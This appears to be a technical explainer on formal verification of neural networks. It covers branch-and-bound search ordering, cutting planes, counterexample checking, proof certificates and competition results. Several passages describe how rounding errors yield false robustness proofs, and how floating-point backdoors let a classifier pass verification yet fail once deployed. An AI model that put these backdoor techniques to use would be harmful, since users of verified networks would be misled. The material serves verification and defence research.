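A candidate may also lie outside the part that produced it. In the half where x3 is inactive, the bound without β gives the candidate (1, 2), where x3 is active. This point is still a counterexample, because an input only has to lie in the original region and violate the specification. A verifier should therefore not reject it for breaking the split.

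Spurious counterexamples usually become rarer as the search goes deeper, because each split replaces the two lines that bound a neuron's output with its exact linear function. Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed state, a linear program describes the network exactly within that branch, and any violation it finds is real.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A neuron split fixes one neuron directly. An input split halves the range of one input, which can narrow the range of every neuron and make several stable at once. In the previous section, dividing the small network's box at x2 = 0 fixed x4 in the lower half and x3 in the upper half. However, the number of parts doubles with each input halved. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 parts, while doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷².

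Input splitting is the better choice when a network has few inputs and many unstable neurons. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, another competition tool, splits both inputs and neurons. Input splitting also works for any activation function with usable bounds, whereas the simple active/inactive split is specific to ReLU. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* describes this flexibility as an advantage of branch and bound over Reluplex and Planet.

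Neuron splitting always ends because the number of neurons is finite. Input splitting may never finish if the largest margin is exactly 0 and occurs where two linear pieces meet, because the upper bound on the margin in the boxes around that point can stay slightly above 0 however small the boxes get. Neither method seems clearly better for finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found more of the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench by splitting neurons, while NeuralSAT found more by splitting inputs.

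### The same tree as DPLL(T)

A branch-and-bound verifier that splits neurons searches the same tree of activation patterns as NeuralSAT. Both bound each case with a relaxation and use a heuristic to choose the next neuron to split. The distinction between branch-and-bound and SMT-based verifiers is loose. Marabou began as an SMT solver, but some researchers now class it as a branch-and-bound tool, and NeuralSAT's parallel version keeps its open cases in a list.

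DPLL(T) solvers and plain branch and bound differ mainly in what they do after ruling out a case. A DPLL(T) solver records a clause, may jump back over decisions that did not contribute to the conflict, and can restart without losing its recorded clauses. Plain branch and bound discards the case and records nothing, so it may refute the same combination of neuron states again elsewhere in the tree.

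Because the parts are independent, the verifier can bound them in any order or all at once, and it can move to a distant part of the tree without undoing any decisions. It also checks a candidate counterexample at every step, so unlike NeuralSAT's published search loop, it can return sat before every neuron has a value.

### When the order of the parts matters

A proof has to prove the specification on every part. The number of parts depends on which splits the verifier chooses, but not on the order in which it visits the parts, because plain branch and bound passes no information between them. For example, the specification x5 ≤ −0.4 is true for the small network, but the relaxation's bound of 0 doesn't prove it. If the verifier splits on x4, the two halves have bounds of −1 and −0.5, so the proof takes three bounds in total. If it splits on x3 first, both halves still have a bound of 0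 and it has to split each of them on x4, so the proof takes seven.

Much of the research on branch and bound has therefore focused on choosing which neurons to branch on. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced a rule that produces much smaller search trees than earlier heuristics. The rule and a new bounding method together cut average verification times by a factor of up to 50.

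The search ends when it finds a counterexample, so the order in which it explores the parts can greatly affect how long it takes. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 parts at the tenth level of a tree yields a counterexample, and no part at an earlier level yields one or can be proved safe. A search that goes level by level computes 1,023 bounds before it reaches the tenth level. A search that always continues with the correct half computes at most 21. A search that picks the correct half 90% of the time at each level has a 35% chance of going straight to the counterexample.

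Accounts differ on the order in which verifiers usually process the parts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that verifiers typically take the part with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree poorly suited to finding counterexamples. Zhou, Brix and colleagues say that implementations slightly favor going deep first because this uses memory more efficiently. The Oliva paper, discussed below, describes the order as first come, first served. Each account may be right about some tools, but the disagreement makes it hard to say what a new ordering rule improves on.

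### BaB-Attack: going deep quickly

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose BaB-Attack, which uses a verifier's bounds to search for counterexamples in networks where ordinary attacks fail. It searches the tree of activation patterns from both ends. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, had already proposed an attack that optimises directly over a network's linear pieces.

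From the top, it runs a beam search, which keeps only a limited number of parts at each stage:

1. Split the current part on D neurons at once, which gives 2ᴰ smaller parts, and bound them all on a graphics processor.
2. Discard the parts whose bounds exclude a violation.
3. Choose K of the others at random. A part whose margin has the upper bound u gets a weight of e^(0.1u), so parts with larger bounds are more likely to be chosen.
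4. Split each chosen part on another D neurons and repeat.

BaB-Attack passes some of the chosen subproblems to an integer programming solver before the search reaches the bottom of the search tree. The beam search has already fixed many neurons in these subproblems, so they are much smaller for the solver.

With the default factor of 0.1, small differences between bounds have little effect on the choice. A part whose bound is larger by 1 gets only 11% more weight, and one whose bound is larger by 10 gets 2.7 times the weight. If all the bounds on a network are within 1 or 2 of each other, step 3 picks almost uniformly at random among the open parts.

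The search from the bottom starts with a pool of inputs that almost violate the specification, found by quick attacks such as PGD. BaB-Attack takes the activation pattern of one of these inputs, frees some neurons to change state while keeping the rest fixed, and uses the solver to look for a violation nearby. On specification B, PGD can end at (1, −2), where both neurons are inactive and the margin is −0.25. Freeing only x4 doesn't help, because no input in the box activates x4 while x3 is inactive. Freeing both leads to the counterexample at (1, 2). The number of freed neurons therefore has to be large enough for the problem to contain a violation but small enough for the solver to handle.

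BaB-Attack also uses the pool to guide its search from the top of the tree. If several near misses share the same states for some neurons, it can fix those neurons in those states and skip many levels. This is a guess, so the discarded cases may contain the only counterexample.

The tests of BaB-Attack used instances that no verifier could prove and no standard attack could break. The standard attacks were AutoAttack and PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, according to Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*. BaB-Attack found counterexamples to some of these instances and was about ten times faster than giving the whole problem to an integer programming solver. It only looks for violations, so it has no certified results to compare. Adding backtracking to its beam search could in theory make it a complete verifier, but Zhang and colleagues say this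 would often take an infeasible amount of time and memory. When BaB-Attack fails, the instance therefore remains unknown.

### Oliva: the most suspicious part first

Oliva keeps the guarantees of branch and bound and changes only the order. A different group, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, give each open part a suspiciousness score. In terms of the margin, it is

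λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · u/u_max,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K the number of neurons in the network, u the upper bound on the margin in this part, and u_max presumably the largest such bound in the tree. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. The reasoning is that a large bound suggests a large violation, and that a bound which is still positive after many splits is less likely to be an artefact of the relaxation.

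The greedy version always expands the part with the highest score. In the paper's worked example, two halves of a problem have bounds of 2 and 1.8. Expanding the half whose bound is 2 first leads directly to a counterexample and saves two bound computations.

The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts poor choices often at first and less often later. At each fork, it compares the scores of the two branches. If the scores differ by d, it picks a branch at random with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise takes the more suspicious one. T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. With a difference of 0.1, the search takes the less suspicious branch 45% of the time at the start, 24% after 200 rounds and practically never after 500.

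In practice, depth has almost no influence on the default score. The test network with the most problems has 6,244 neurons, so one more split adds 0.5/6,244, or 0.00008. A bound that is larger by 1% of u_max adds 0.005, as much as about 62 splits. Greedy Oliva therefore comes close to taking the worst bound first, which the BaB-Attack paper considers unsuitable. Tests on 25 problems support this. The average speedup over first come, first served varied only between 3.39 and 4.69 as λ went from 0, which ignores depth, to 1.

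The main experiment covered 690 robustness problems on two digit classifiers and three colour-image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The baseline used the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons as Oliva, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order in which Oliva explores subproblems.

| Networks | Problems | Baseline solved | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
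|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 178 | 161 | 162 | 152 |
| Colour images | 512 | 115 | 377 | 358 |

Oliva was clearly faster than the baseline on the specifications that the tools falsified. The greedy version's median speedup was about 2.5 on one colour-image network and around 3 on another. On certified specifications, both versions of Oliva took about as long as the baseline, as expected for a method that visits the same parts in a different order. The additional problems solved on colour images must therefore be mostly violations, although Zhang and colleagues do not give separate counts.

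On one problem, greedy Oliva was about 50 times slower than the baseline, presumably because it followed its scores away from a counterexample that the simpler order reached early. The randomness in the annealing version can help in such cases. On 34 violated problems, the researchers compared this version with ABONN, an earlier method that explores the tree by a fixed policy. On many of the hardest problems, ABONN failed and repeated runs of Oliva succeeded, although repeating runs takes more total time.

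It is unclear how much of this gain would remain in a tool that runs an attack first, because the baseline runs no separate attack and the paper doesn't report how many of the violations PGD alone would have found. The comparison with established verifiers is also weak. Greedy Oliva solved 539 problems, against 343 for NeuralSAT and 307 for α,β-CROWN, but the tests ran on an eight-core processor, and the paper doesn't mention a GPU, which α,β-CROWN is designed to use.

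### BICCOS: learning from closed parts

BICCOS, a method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, carries information from closed parts to open ones. It expresses each closed part as a cutting plane, a linear inequality that tightens the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network.

Let aᵢ be the on/off variable of neuron i, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If a part closes with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive, at least one of them must be active in any violation, so

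a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

As a clause, "neuron 1 active or neuron 3 active" has no effect until the search makes one of the two inactive. The inequality can help earlier. Before any split on these neurons, a relaxation may set both variables to 0.3. Their sum is then 0.6, which the inequality forbids, so the bound may improve in parts where neither neuron has a state yet. In general, if a part closes with the neurons in P active and those in Q inactive, the cut is

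(sum of aᵢ over P) − (sum of aᵢ over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

A cut that lists the whole path of splits is as weak as a whole-path clause, because every other part of the tree already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the path. It scores each split by how much the bound improved when the verifier made that split. It keeps splits with a positive β-type multiplier, because the current bound depends on them. It then drops the lowest-scoring half of the rest and recomputes the bound. If that part of the tree still closes, the shorter path gives a stronger cut.

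Suppose the verifier closes the part of specification B where x3 is active and x4 is inactive. The full cut is a₃ − a₄ ≤ 0. The part still closes without the split on x3, so the cut becomes a₄ ≥ 1, which means x4 must be active. Clause learning derived the same fact earlier.

BICCOS can also merge cuts using the resolution rule, written as inequalities. For example, adding a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0 gives 2a₁ ≤ 1, so a₁ must be 0, since it can only be 0 or 1.

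Learning makes the order in which parts are visited matter for proofs too. BICCOS visits the shallowest parts first, because a part that closes after few splits gives a cut with few terms. It can also grow several small trees with different splits before the main search, pool their cuts, and continue with only one of the trees. This resembles a restart that keeps its learned clauses, except that it happens only once, at the beginning.

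Compared with the same verifier without cuts, BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 119 to 125 and from 135 to 140 on two large image benchmarks. On a third, the number rose from 20 to 26, but cuts from an integer programming solver had already raised it to 25. The largest gain was on a colour-image network, where verified accuracy rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. BICCOS's own cuts in their basic form reached 52%. Attacks give an upper bound of 65% on the true figure for that network.

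These figures include only proofs. The published algorithm returns either unsat or unknown, so the other components of α,β-CROWN have to find counterexamples. Like learned clauses, the cuts don't indicate where a violation is.

BICCOS does much of what clause learning does in a SAT solver. A cut with few terms can even have the effect of a backjump, because a₄ ≥ 1 closes every open part in which x4 is inactive. However, BICCOS lacks conflict analysis. A SAT solver traces a contradiction back through the reasons for each assignment, while BICCOS uses a heuristic to choose which splits to drop and checks the choice by computing another bound. Zhou and colleagues leave turning a SAT solver's learned conflicts into cuts for future work. The 2026 lookahead method by Davis and Wu, described earlier, can also shorten the combinations that α,β-CROWN records.

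### Clip-and-Verify: tighter ranges within a part

Clip-and-Verify uses the constraint from a split to shrink the input box and tighten the old neuron ranges, which the shortcut leaves unchanged. In the half where x3 is inactive, x2 is at most x1 − 2. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 is at most −1, and since x2 is at least −2, x1 is at least 0. On this smaller box, z4 is at most −1, so x4 is inactive and the verifier can close this half without another split. Zhou and colleagues report that such an update took 0.3 seconds, in the same example where recomputing all the ranges took 10 seconds.

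The verifier can use the same arithmetic to detect empty parts. If it also assumes that x4 is active, then z4 > 0 must hold, which is impossible on the smaller box, so it can discard that part before computing a bound on the output.

This method takes its inequalities from the splits and the output condition of the current part and passes nothing to other parts, so it is not clause learning. The two methods therefore complement each other, and α,β-CROWN includes both.

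The smaller boxes may be more useful than the tighter bounds for finding counterexamples. In the previous section, one split and two cuts reduced the search for a violation of specification B to inputs with x1 above 0.79 and x2 above 0.96. Counterexamples fill about a fifth of that box, compared with 1/192 of the original one. PGD fails from three quarters of the starting points in the original box but succeeds from every point in the smaller one, because x4 is active throughout the smaller box. A verifier could restart its attack whenever clipping shrinks a box substantially, which would take perhaps a few dozen gradient computations each time.

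## Checking a reported counterexample or proof

A verifier that returns sat also returns an input, and anyone can check that input without trusting the verifier:

1. Confirm that the input meets the input condition.
2. Run the original network on it.
3. Recompute the margin from the output.

Specification B requires x5 ≤ −0.75, and the reported counterexample is (1, 2). This point lies in the box, and running the network on it gives x3 = 1.5, x4 = 2 and x5 = −0.5. The counterexample is real because the margin, −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, is positive.

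Step 2 must use the original network because verifiers often simplify their own copy, for instance by merging neurons that are always active into the next layer. Rounding slightly changes the merged weights. The check should also ignore any output the verifier reports. Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools in the 2025 competition gave no output, or one that differed from that of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs and recomputed them.

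If the check fails, as it does for a spurious candidate from a relaxation, the specification is still undecided.

### When the margin is close to zero

A margin of 0.25 is much larger than the rounding error. Rounding can cause problems when the margin is tiny or the input lies on the edge of its region.

An input can fall just outside the region because computers round the numbers they store. The closest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If the input condition is x ≤ 0.1 and the checker compares in 64-bit arithmetic, it rejects this input. When Jia and Rinard (2020) built counterexamples in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they avoided this by moving the limits inwards, one representable number at a time, until the inputs met the condition in both precisions.

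Strict inequalities need similar care. The specification x5 ≤ −0.5 holds for the small network because the largest value x5 can reach is −0.5. A violation would require x5 > −0.5, but a linear program can express only x5 ≥ −0.5, so a solver may return (1, 2) as a counterexample. The margin at that input is exactly 0, so it does not violate the specification. The same input would violate the specification x5 < −0.5.

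The output can also depend on the machine. Floating-point addition rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Each pre-activation in a large network is a long sum, and different processors and software libraries add its terms in different orders. An input with a margin near zero may therefore violate the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another.

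For a ReLU network, a checker can avoid rounding by using exact fractions, since the stored weights are fractions and the network only adds, multiplies and compares. This settles whether the reported input is a counterexample for the mathematical network. To check a deployed system, one should also run the input on that system's software and hardware.

### The 2026 competition rules

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem. In the earlier example, the specification x5 ≤ −0.5 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could submit (1.0001, 2), which lies outside the box and gives x5 = −0.49985. The organisers would have to accept both this sat answer and another tool's correct unsat answer.

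The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must meet its condition exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0) on a CPU, and there are two ways to score:

- If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered unsat is wrong.
- If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against tools that answered unsat.

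For example, x5 ≤ −0.49995 is true for the small network, and (1, 2) falls short of violating it by 0.00005. A tool gets full points whether it submits this input or proves the specification. A false sat can therefore still earn points, but it no longer discredits a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another runtime might classify a borderline case differently. Using a fixed runtime version makes the result reproducible, which is probably as much as we can expect from a competition.

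### How rounding produces a false proof

No single run can confirm unsat. If the verifier miscalculates one bound, it may discard a part that contains a counterexample.

Suppose a verifier uses 32-bit arithmetic and the margin is (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, with x between 0 and 1. The largest margin is 1, at x = 1. But in 32-bit arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the verifier computes an upper bound of 0 and reports that no violation exists. The standard remedy is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Then 2²⁴ + 1 becomes 2²⁴ + 2, and the bound is 2, which is too high but valid.

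Jia and Rinard showed that ordinary trained networks can trigger such errors. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to Gurobi, using a digit classifier and a colour-image classifier. The attack looked for inputs where the verifier's answer was only just "robust":

1. Darken an image until the verifier still proves the network robust around it but no longer does so when the brightness factor falls by another 10⁻⁷.
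2. Use the verifier to find the allowed perturbation that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
3. Change small patches of the perturbed image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that help, until the real network misclassifies it.

They tried this on 32 images for each of the two classifiers, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, which makes 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a misclassified image that, according to MIPVerify, could not exist. Of these cases, 66 involved the colour classifier and 16 the digit classifier. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82, which is half of the cases in which they tried it.

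Jia and Rinard picked images at the very edge of robustness, so these results don't mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. They warn that proving robustness at a perturbation size of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, to allow for rounding errors, doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, because a network can amplify those errors.

Jia and Rinard's second attack targeted CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose bound propagation α,β-CROWN builds on. CROWN couldn't prove robustness for any of the 32 darkened digit images, so its looser bounds had protected it from the first attack. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network in which one neuron is always inactive in exact arithmetic, but only by a small margin, and the label changes if the neuron's output exceeds 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding errors activated the neuron in all five implementations. The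 network multiplies its scores by 10⁷ at the end, so the difference between the labels' scores looks normal.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be wrong about a deployed network even when careful rounding makes its bounds correct for the mathematical network, because the two networks are different functions. They showed this by adding backdoors to a digit classifier. Each backdoor contains a neuron that adds up constants, and its result depends only on how the machine does the addition. For example, a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The rest of the backdoor uses this output to switch the network to wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

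Three other backdoors are triggered by the order in which numbers are added. A network with one of these backdoors had an accuracy of 0.11% when PyTorch, a machine-learning library, processed one image at a time on a graphics processor, and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images for each type of backdoor. A configuration missed a backdoor if it certified any image as robust.

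| Backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy for verifiers | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 10 of 10 |

The six that missed the harder order backdoor were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three configurations of β-CROWN. GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN are both part of α,β-CROWN. The other four (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) detected it, but Szász and colleagues call this a lucky accident, possibly caused by wider bounds. They didn't test NeuralSAT, but it probably has the same weakness because it computes its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN.

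The hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran the networks, so that row shows a failure that is possible but was not observed. All four backdoors also rely on huge constants that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The main danger is therefore a network from an untrusted supplier who knows where it will run.

Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help here, because the deployed network doesn't use it. If the deployed network always adds in the same known order, a verifier can compute valid bounds for it by using interval arithmetic in that order, at the same precision and with outward rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest instead changing the network so that its weights and activations take only widely spaced values. Every machine can then round away its errors and get the same result.

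### A certificate for one case

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Instead of trusting the whole verifier, a user can have it produce a proof certificate, a record that can be checked by a much simpler program called a proof checker.

For linear constraints, the certificate is a list of multipliers, like the weights *PICID* uses to identify the cause of a conflict. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are non-negative multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction.

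Specification A requires x5 ≤ 0. When both neurons are active, x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, so a violation would need 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 > 3.

| Inequality | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1.5 | 1.5x1 ≤ 1.5 |
| x2 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | 0.5x2 ≤ 1 |
| 3 < 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 1 | 3 < 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 |

After x1 and x2 cancel, the three results sum to 3 < 2.5, which is false. The numbers 1.5, 0.5 and 1 are therefore a certificate that this case contains no violation. The verifier has to solve a linear program to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

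### A tree of certificates

A full proof has one certificate for each case, arranged in a tree that follows the verifier's splits. If the verifier splits specification A on x4 and then on x3, the tree has three leaves:

| Case | What the constraints imply | Why this is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| x4 inactive | x5 = −x3 − 1 ≤ −1 | a violation needs x5 > 0 |
| x4 active, x3 inactive | z3 = 0.5z4 + 1.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5 | an inactive x3 needs z3 ≤ 0 |
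| x4 active, x3 active | x5 ≤ −0.5 | a violation needs x5 > 0 |

The checker confirms that the root of the tree contains the original network and specification, that every split has both an active and an inactive branch, and that the multipliers at every leaf produce a contradiction. If all three checks pass, no counterexample exists, regardless of how the verifier found the proof.

A counterexample is a short list of numbers, but the proof tree can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (2025)* notes that the number of splits, and with it the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

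### Marabou's proofs

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to Marabou. Since the simplex method already produces the multipliers, Marabou only has to keep track of them. It also tightens thousands of bounds as it runs, and storing a proof of each would take too much memory. So it keeps one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates each list when its bound changes.

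Some deductions come from the ReLU rather than the linear equations. For example, if a neuron's output can't exceed 5, neither can its pre-activation. Marabou records these as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows one of a fixed list of rules.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou returned unsat for 113 of them. Producing proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than solving the query. But they switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with a full version of Marabou is probably larger. The proofs also don't cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search, so an error there would go unnoticed.

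The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that it contained no violation. The answers were right despite the wrong multipliers, which were probably caused by rounding. *PICID* builds this remedy into its proofs by testing each list of multipliers before writing it down and marking any case that fails the test for an outside solver.

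The first checker was a C++ program, so users had to trust that program too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification (2023)* describes a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This version computes with unlimited precision, which removes rounding errors but makes large proofs slower to check. According to Wu and colleagues, only some of Marabou's features supported proof production as of 2024, and a formally verified checker was still in development.

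### Proofs from NeuralSAT and other verifiers

The 2023 paper that introduced NeuralSAT suggested getting proofs from its clause learning, since resolution records why each combination of cases fails. The group later chose a simpler format that doesn't depend on clause learning. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer define this format, the activation pattern tree proof (APTP), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. It lists the neuron states at each leaf and contains no multipliers. For specification A, the hidden-neuron part of the file could consist of two cases, "x4 inactive" and "x4 active". Any verifier that splits on neurons can write such a file, and the researchers describe the added work as minimal.

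The checker does more work than Marabou's. It reads the weights from the ONNX file, builds a mixed-integer program for each leaf, and uses Gurobi to confirm that the program has no solution. Some neurons may still be undecided at a leaf, in which case Gurobi may have to split cases itself.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes a checker with about 800 lines of code, compared with around 20,000 for NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN. The checker's correctness proof assumes a correct solver, but Gurobi uses floating-point arithmetic, and the researchers suggest using several solvers as a safeguard. The mixed-integer program also needs valid bounds for each neuron, because a wrong bound could exclude real behaviour of the network. A checker for Marabou's certificates needs a solver only for the leaves it rejects.

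The tests covered 400 problems on 16 networks with up to several thousand neurons. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports in its abstract that the checker clearly outperformed earlier ones and worked with proofs from different verifiers. That makes it more practical for larger networks, but Marabou's certificates are stronger evidence where they are available.

### Planted counterexamples

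Few verifiers produce proofs, so most of the evidence about their reliability comes from testing. The competition compares the tools' answers, so a wrong report that a specification is true goes unnoticed unless some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported that every specification in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, was true. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them, and the organisers only later traced the answers to a problem with an external solver.

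SoundnessBench avoids this problem with its 206 hidden counterexamples, because an unsat answer on any instance that has one is certainly wrong. Zhou and colleagues added the regular instances so that developers can't assume that every unsat answer is wrong.

| Verifier | False proofs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
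| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh networks and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

(The counts follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report.)

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean and then moves the window along. The library that both tools use to compute bounds, auto_LiRPA, assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. In these networks it didn't, so the library computed bounds for a different network. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share a library.

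Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. Marabou's 2024 version made no errors, but neither it nor PyRAT supports vision transformers, where 19 of the 29 false proofs occurred. A clean result in this test is also easy to get, because a tool that times out on every instance gives no wrong answers.

NeuralSAT had given wrong answers before. According to its project page, it came fourth in the 2023 competition, its first, because of implementation bugs that produced unsound results. The developers say they have since fixed these bugs. The page doesn't describe the bugs, so it's unclear whether they involved the search algorithm. The pooling error appeared in tests published at the end of 2024, after the developers had announced the fixes, and came from outside NeuralSAT's own code.

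### Unknown and timeout

If a verifier returns unknown or runs out of time, the specification may be true, or it may have a counterexample that the tool didn't find. The NeuralSAT page describes these answers as applying to a property that "cannot be proved", which could be misread as meaning that the property is true but hard to prove.

A search that stops early can still produce useful results if the verifier reports them. On specification B, the triangle relaxation doesn't settle whether the specification holds, but it proves that x5 never exceeds 0, so no output exceeds the limit of −0.75 by more than 0.75. If the verifier then rules out the case where x4 is inactive and stops, it has also proved that three quarters of the box contain no counterexample. All the counterexamples lie in the remaining quarter, so this doesn't make the specification 75% likely to be true.

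A timeout also doesn't make the specification likely to be true. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN left about 186 of the 206 planted instances undecided after 100 seconds, though the specification was false in every one of them.

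## Comparing the methods on falsification and certification

The broadest comparison of verifiers is the annual competition VNN-COMP, which runs every entrant on the same problems. According to its website, it is meant to help show which methods work best on which problems. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Eleven teams had entered 13 tools, and the regular track contained 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks (sets of related problems). The 2025 final ranking had seven tools, after an eighth team withdrew. That year's regular track had 16 benchmarks, and an extended track had nine more that fewer than half of the participants had voted for.

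The table gives the regular-track results that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026. The problems changed between the two years, so the numbers are comparable only within each year.

| Tool, by 2026 rank | Violated, 2025 | Certified, 2025 | Violated, 2026 | Certified, 2026 | Errors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
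| Vibecheck | – | – | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
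| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN led on both counts in both years. Marabou entered neither time, so there are no current figures for it on these problems. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was new in 2026. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it made no errors. Like α,β-CROWN, it runs branch and bound on a graphics processor.

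The error column combines wrong answers with sat answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples, which explains why it has 955 errors and no violations.

### One benchmark supplies most of the violations

Of the 1,182 violations that α,β-CROWN found, 662 come from safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. Each specification requires the classifier to give the right label throughout a box that contains rewordings of a sentence, and tools get 20 seconds to check it. Another 127 come from an image classifier benchmark that CORA's developers proposed. These two benchmarks account for two thirds of the total.

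The ranking by violations therefore depends heavily on safeNLP. NeuralSAT ranks seventh overall, behind even SuperSimple, which searches for violations only with PGD. Without safeNLP, NeuralSAT finds 425 violations and ranks fourth, behind α,β-CROWN (520), Vibecheck (499) and PyRAT (433).

NeuralSAT did badly on safeNLP because the organisers counted 86 of its answers as errors. It ran the same code version as in 2025, when it made only five errors in the whole regular track. The most likely cause is the new rule that a counterexample must meet the input condition exactly. NeuralSAT's 573 accepted violations and 86 errors add up to 659, three short of the 662 violations that the best tools found, so many of the 86 may have been counterexamples just outside their boxes. However, the published totals don't separate these from false proofs.

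### How far a plain attack gets

SuperSimple makes it possible to estimate how much of the falsification is due to attacks. Kaulen wrote it as a minimal baseline. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the specification with the bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if the bounds are too loose. It never splits a case, so all 1,007 violations it found come from PGD.

SuperSimple finds 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN, but its 544 proofs are only 27% of α,β-CROWN's total. The table shows the same pattern on several benchmarks.

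| Benchmark | SuperSimple: violated / certified | α,β-CROWN: violated / certified | NeuralSAT: violated / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 54 | 47 / 139 | 44 / 139 |
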